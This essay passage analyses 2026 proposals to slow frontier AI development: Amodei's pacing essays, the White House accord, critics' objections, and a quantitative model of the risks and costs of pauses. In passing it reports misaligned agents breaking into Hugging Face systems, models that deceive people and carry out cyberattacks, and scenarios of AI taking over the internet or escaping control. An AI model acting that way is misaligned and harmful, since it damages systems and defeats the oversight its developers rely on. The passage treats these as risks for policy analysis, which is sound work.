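Axios describes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as a leading proponent of acceleration. He said the break-in was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it had made OpenAI pause its own training. He added that AI companies might have to slow down so that society could prepare for more capable systems.

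By the end of July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies had signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. The signatories said that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to control them. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for pacing.

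The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Someone can want the ability to slow AI development while hoping never to slow it sharply, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* mentions a signatory who thinks pacing could do more harm than good. Someone who shares Thiel's fear of world government would answer that officials who have the ability to slow development will use it.

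The lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws went further in a statement that the New York State Assembly (2026) published on 4 September. They urged the companies to begin pacing frontier AI together, which they considered probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

### Amodei's proposals

On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower growth in AI capabilities. Amodei's reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and that the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a large group of misaligned agents might do. He worried that within six to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Researchers can soon check part of this forecast, unlike a forecast of extinction, by testing how well agents attack simulated networks.

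His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order.

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, so that they can check how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
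3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

Amodei also tried to explain what researchers would do with the time gained by a pause, a question that had troubled earlier proposals. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn much more from them. He thinks an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk.

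He thinks delay can do harm. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he expects AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, a year's delay could lead to many deaths, so his case depends on the extra safety outweighing them.

Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed that the industry should slow down. According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, OpenAI had already paused training on its newest model for just over two weeks, and its largest planned training run was reportedly still on hold. Altman also promised to admit outside evaluators. But in a post quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?*, he said that pacing did not mean stopping and that progress would remain rapid.

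On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a White House accord on "super intelligence", the name Trump had just ordered the government to use for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as voluntary. Each company promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the process. These measures might catch a dangerous model, but the accord does not limit how fast companies develop the next one.

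On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and set speed limits on AI that improves AI. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build a stronger one. They would have to meet safety thresholds before going further. Amodei said Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

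The proposals met with "a chilly reception outside Anthropic", according to Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*.

### Trump's "hoax" and the race with China

WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that two days after Amodei's first essay, Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". If he is right, a slowdown sacrifices the benefits of AI for very little. But he offered no evidence about how the agents behaved at Hugging Face and no reason to think stronger ones would be easier to control. The accord he signed later that month commits companies to stop their models from hacking into other systems in unintended ways, which implies that AI can get out of control on a smaller scale.

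Trump's other objection could apply even if the danger is real. At the signing he said, "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," and added that there would probably be no second place, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Someone who believes this may accept a large risk of disaster to avoid losing to China.

Amodei shares some of this fear. He opposes a full pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He wants the United States to keep restricting exports to China while it seeks cooperation on safety, and he thinks the American lead is large enough to allow some delay.

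The AI Futures Project, which favours pacing, estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead. It thinks the closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped advancing. On that estimate, the United States could take the first of Amodei's extra years alone, but it would need China to slow down too before taking a second. Export controls might lengthen the lead, but they also make an agreement harder. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by Alberto, reports that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and keep the country out of global rule-making.

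China and the United States may still cooperate on something narrower. Amodei's November essay mentions White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help each government learn about accidents in the other country, though it would not slow anyone down.

### Whether the companies are protecting themselves

Michael Burry, an investor known for predicting the 2008 housing crash, called the proposals self-serving. He argued that OpenAI and Anthropic would benefit if everyone slowed down, because competitors were catching up with them. He also thought that warnings about dangerous AI could be useful "hype & puffery" before the companies sold shares to the public. Albergotti (2026) took a similar view of their motives in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, noting that a race costing billions may not be the best sales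 pitch.

Whether pacing helps the leading companies depends on the rule. A limit on the most capable models would hold back the leaders and let others catch up. Expensive audits for every developer would favor the leaders, because large companies can afford them more easily than small ones. Trump predicted that strong regulation would bankrupt the industry's leaders, so he and Burry can't both be right about the same rules.

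The evidence about motives is mixed. A company that delays a training run loses money and some of its lead, though a few weeks is not a large sacrifice. In October, a leak revealed a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. In *AI #191*, Mowshowitz describes it as similar to but weaker than the Frontier Act, a bipartisan bill that would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".

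David Sacks said that if the companies' unreleased models were really dangerous, they should slow down themselves without asking for special treatment from regulators. OpenAI and Anthropic have each slowed down for a few weeks. For a longer slowdown, each would want to know that the others were slowing too, but antitrust law may forbid competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. Amodei therefore asked the government to allow some agreements. Altman thought companies could begin without an exemption, which is true of safety tests but less clearly true of a shared limit on progress.

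AI could be dangerous even if the companies are acting out of self-interest. But a regulator has good reason not to let them write the rules or choose their own inspectors.

### Critics who want a ban

Other critics thought Amodei had asked for too little. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence permanently. A summary of their bill defines superintelligence to include systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance", according to WLRN. That definition is much broader than Bostrom's, and it could cover existing systems that outperform people at many kinds of mental work. A law would have to specify which tasks count, or companies and courts would argue for years about whether a model was legal.

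Amodei answered that stopping AI is neither feasible nor desirable. Besides his worry about authoritarian states, he cited the benefits of AI and his belief that people can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz replied that Amodei had not explained why he thinks superintelligence can be built safely, or how he would find out if he was wrong. Mowshowitz wanted Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every country joined it. The answer would show how much of Amodei's objection to a pause comes from concern about China and how much from confidence in Anthropic's methods.

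Mowshowitz also found that outside evaluators were not getting the full access the companies had promised, partly because companies want to protect trade secrets. This seriously weakens a plan that relies on evaluators to check everything else. A company could obey a limit on its largest training run while making progress in a project that no evaluator had seen.

### An accelerationist argument for going slower

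The dispute also divided people who want AI to advance quickly. Rao defended pacing in September under the slogan "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", which adapts a saying popular among soldiers. Going slower could produce more progress if haste causes interruptions. A developer that works at 90% of full speed for a year gets further than one that works at full speed for ten months and then has to stop for two. OpenAI's pause of just over two weeks was about 4% of a year, so avoiding a similar pause would justify only a small slowdown. A serious accident could delay progress for much longer, particularly if the public turned against AI as Germans turned against nuclear power after Fukushima.

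The argument doesn't rely on longtermism or a high chance of extinction, so it could appeal to people who aren't persuaded by Bostrom's reasoning. But it gives a single company only a weak reason to slow down, because careful developers also lose time if another developer's accident leads a government to restrict the whole industry. An accelerationist who accepts the argument should therefore want rules that bind the most reckless company, though many accelerationists dislike such rules.

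A case for delay based only on speed also justifies no more delay than faster progress is later expected to make up. If AI had a 5% chance of killing everyone and a ten-year delay would halve that risk, Bostrom's 2003 reasoning would favour the delay even if it never led to faster progress, while someone who cared only about speed would have no reason to accept it.

### Four ways to slow a company down

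People who agree on pacing still have to decide what to restrict. The AI Futures Project has suggested four options, and Gan compares what inspectors would have to check for each.

| Option | The AI Futures Project's example | What inspectors would check |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All computing power serves customers | That no computers train or improve models |
| Minimum shares | At least 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for published safety research | How the company divides its computing power |
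| Older models for AI research | Researchers use models from nine months earlier | Which models the researchers use |
| Risk ceiling | Each company may cause a 1% existential risk per month | The risk itself, as outside assessors judge it |

Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days resembles the third option but is much shorter. It is meant to address the feedback loop that worries him most, in which each model helps build the next.

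A risk ceiling limits what people care about, but it is the hardest rule to enforce. Inspectors can count chips, whereas two competent assessors might disagree by a factor of ten about the chance that a model will escape human control. The example is also less strict than it sounds, because if three companies each cause a 1% risk every month for a year, the risks add up to 0.36 and the chance of catastrophe is about 30%.

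### Why extra time can add risk

Gan assumes that slowing down increases state risk, because each model stays in use longer, but doesn't change transition risk, because developers still take the same steps.

Suppose the models in use carry a state risk of 1% a month, and developing their successors carries a transition risk of 0.2 in total. If the work takes ten months, the cumulative risk is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, which gives a 26% chance of catastrophe. If it takes 20 months, the cumulative risk is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, and the chance of catastrophe is 33%. The slower schedule is safer only if people use the extra time to reduce the cumulative risk by more than a quarter.

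In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's terms, Gan assumes that ζ equals 1, meaning that the danger of each step doesn't depend on how quickly it is taken. If moving faster does make each step more dangerous, slowing down could reduce risk even without any new safety research.

In the model, safety research produces knowledge that protects against every later system. Let m be the amount of safety knowledge that a month of research adds, A the cumulative risk still ahead, and w the monthly state risk of the current model. A short pause is worthwhile if

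mA > w.

The left side is the future risk that a month of research removes, and the right side is the risk of waiting that month. Gan's 75% chance of losing control of AI over 18 months at full speed corresponds to a cumulative risk of 1.386 (−ln 0.25). At the start, m is 0.086 and w is 0.002, so a month's pause removes about 0.119 (0.086 × 1.386) and adds 0.002.

The table applies his formula to a 12-month pause at the start, with development unchanged afterwards. The risk at full speed stays at 75%, and only the effectiveness of safety research varies.

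| Productivity of safety research | Chance of catastrophe after a 12-month pause |
|---|---|
| None | 76% |
| Half of Gan's figure | 57% |
| Gan's figure | 40% |
| Twice Gan's figure | 17% |

A shorter pause would lower the chance by less. Using Gan's figure, a three-month pause at the start would lower it from 75% to 66%. Amodei's wait would apply to more than one new model, so the waits together might give more protection. But companies could keep improving their AI in other ways during each wait.

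With safety research at its usual level, a pause that starts after about month 16 adds more risk than it removes. Three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months, when the models are strongest. If developers stopped just before the final step and learned nothing, the models already in use would have about a 45% chance of causing a catastrophe within a month.

That result depends on the assumption that the danger ends once AI surpasses the top human experts, perhaps because a system still under control could help align its successors. If the danger continued after that, new safety knowledge could still reduce many risks, so a late pause would look better.

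### A limit on danger and a limit on delay

Gan asks whether a regulator can promise both a ceiling on monthly risk and a deadline that keeps a rival from overtaking. He sets the ceiling at about 4.9% for three companies combined. The deadline lets developers reach each level of capability at most 12 months later than they would have at full speed.

Without any safety research, the strongest model would carry a state risk 57 times the ceiling, so researchers would have to halve the risk almost six times. At the productivity Gan assumes, each halving takes 2.9 months if they use all the company's computing power, so the work takes at least 17.2 months. The deadline allows 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 of delay. If research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, 30 months would not be enough, and no plan could keep both promises.

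This is only a minimum, since developers also need computers to build the AI. Gan's plan, a year of safety research followed by the original 18-month schedule, fulfills both promises if the research is at least 69% as productive as he supposes. At exactly 69%, the plan leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, while the 75% chance at full speed assumes his own productivity figure.

Customers lose 13% of the five-year value of AI services, but they get no service at all for the first 30 months. The five-year loss is small only because Gan expects the later AI to be much more valuable. A hospital that relied on AI would have to do without it for two and a half years, a far harsher restriction than most pacing proposals would impose. An accelerationist could reasonably say that the plan brings back the deaths from delay that Andreessen warned about.

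The plan also needs funding. Gan assumes computing power doubles every six months, so it would grow 32-fold over the 30 months, during which the company would have no income from customers. Investors might refuse to fund the new chips, and without those chips the company could not repeat the original schedule using only an eighth of its computers. A government could pay instead, but it would then own a large stake in the project it was supposed to regulate.

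All these percentages rest on the AI Futures Project's judgments, including one that a system of outside risk assessment would lower the 75% to about 40%. Gan treated that system as equivalent to a year's pause and calculated that, for the pause to have the same effect, a month of safety research at the usual level would have to remove 8.3% of all later risk. Anyone who doubts either the 40% estimate or the equivalence to a pause has no reason to trust the 8.3% figure.

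Gan reran the scenario with total risks of 25%, 10% and 5%. The required productivity stayed the same because he lowered the ceiling along with the risk. But the case for the plan becomes much weaker. At a total risk of 5%, customers would give up the same services to remove at most five percentage points of risk, rather than most of 75 points.

Even the advice to do safety research first is uncertain. If stronger models make the research three times as productive, and half of what researchers learn early becomes useless later, a 12-month pause works best if it begins after about nine months. The chance of catastrophe is then 27%, compared with 30% if the pause begins immediately. Amodei's comparison with bacteria suggests that models can be too weak to teach researchers much, but in this example starting too early raises the risk by only three percentage points.

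Better measurements of what safety research achieves would help customers as well as regulators. If a regulator knew that the research was as productive as Gan supposes, the cheapest version of his plan would need 7.5 months of safety research at the start instead of 12, and customers would lose 4.1% of the five-year value of AI services instead of 13%.
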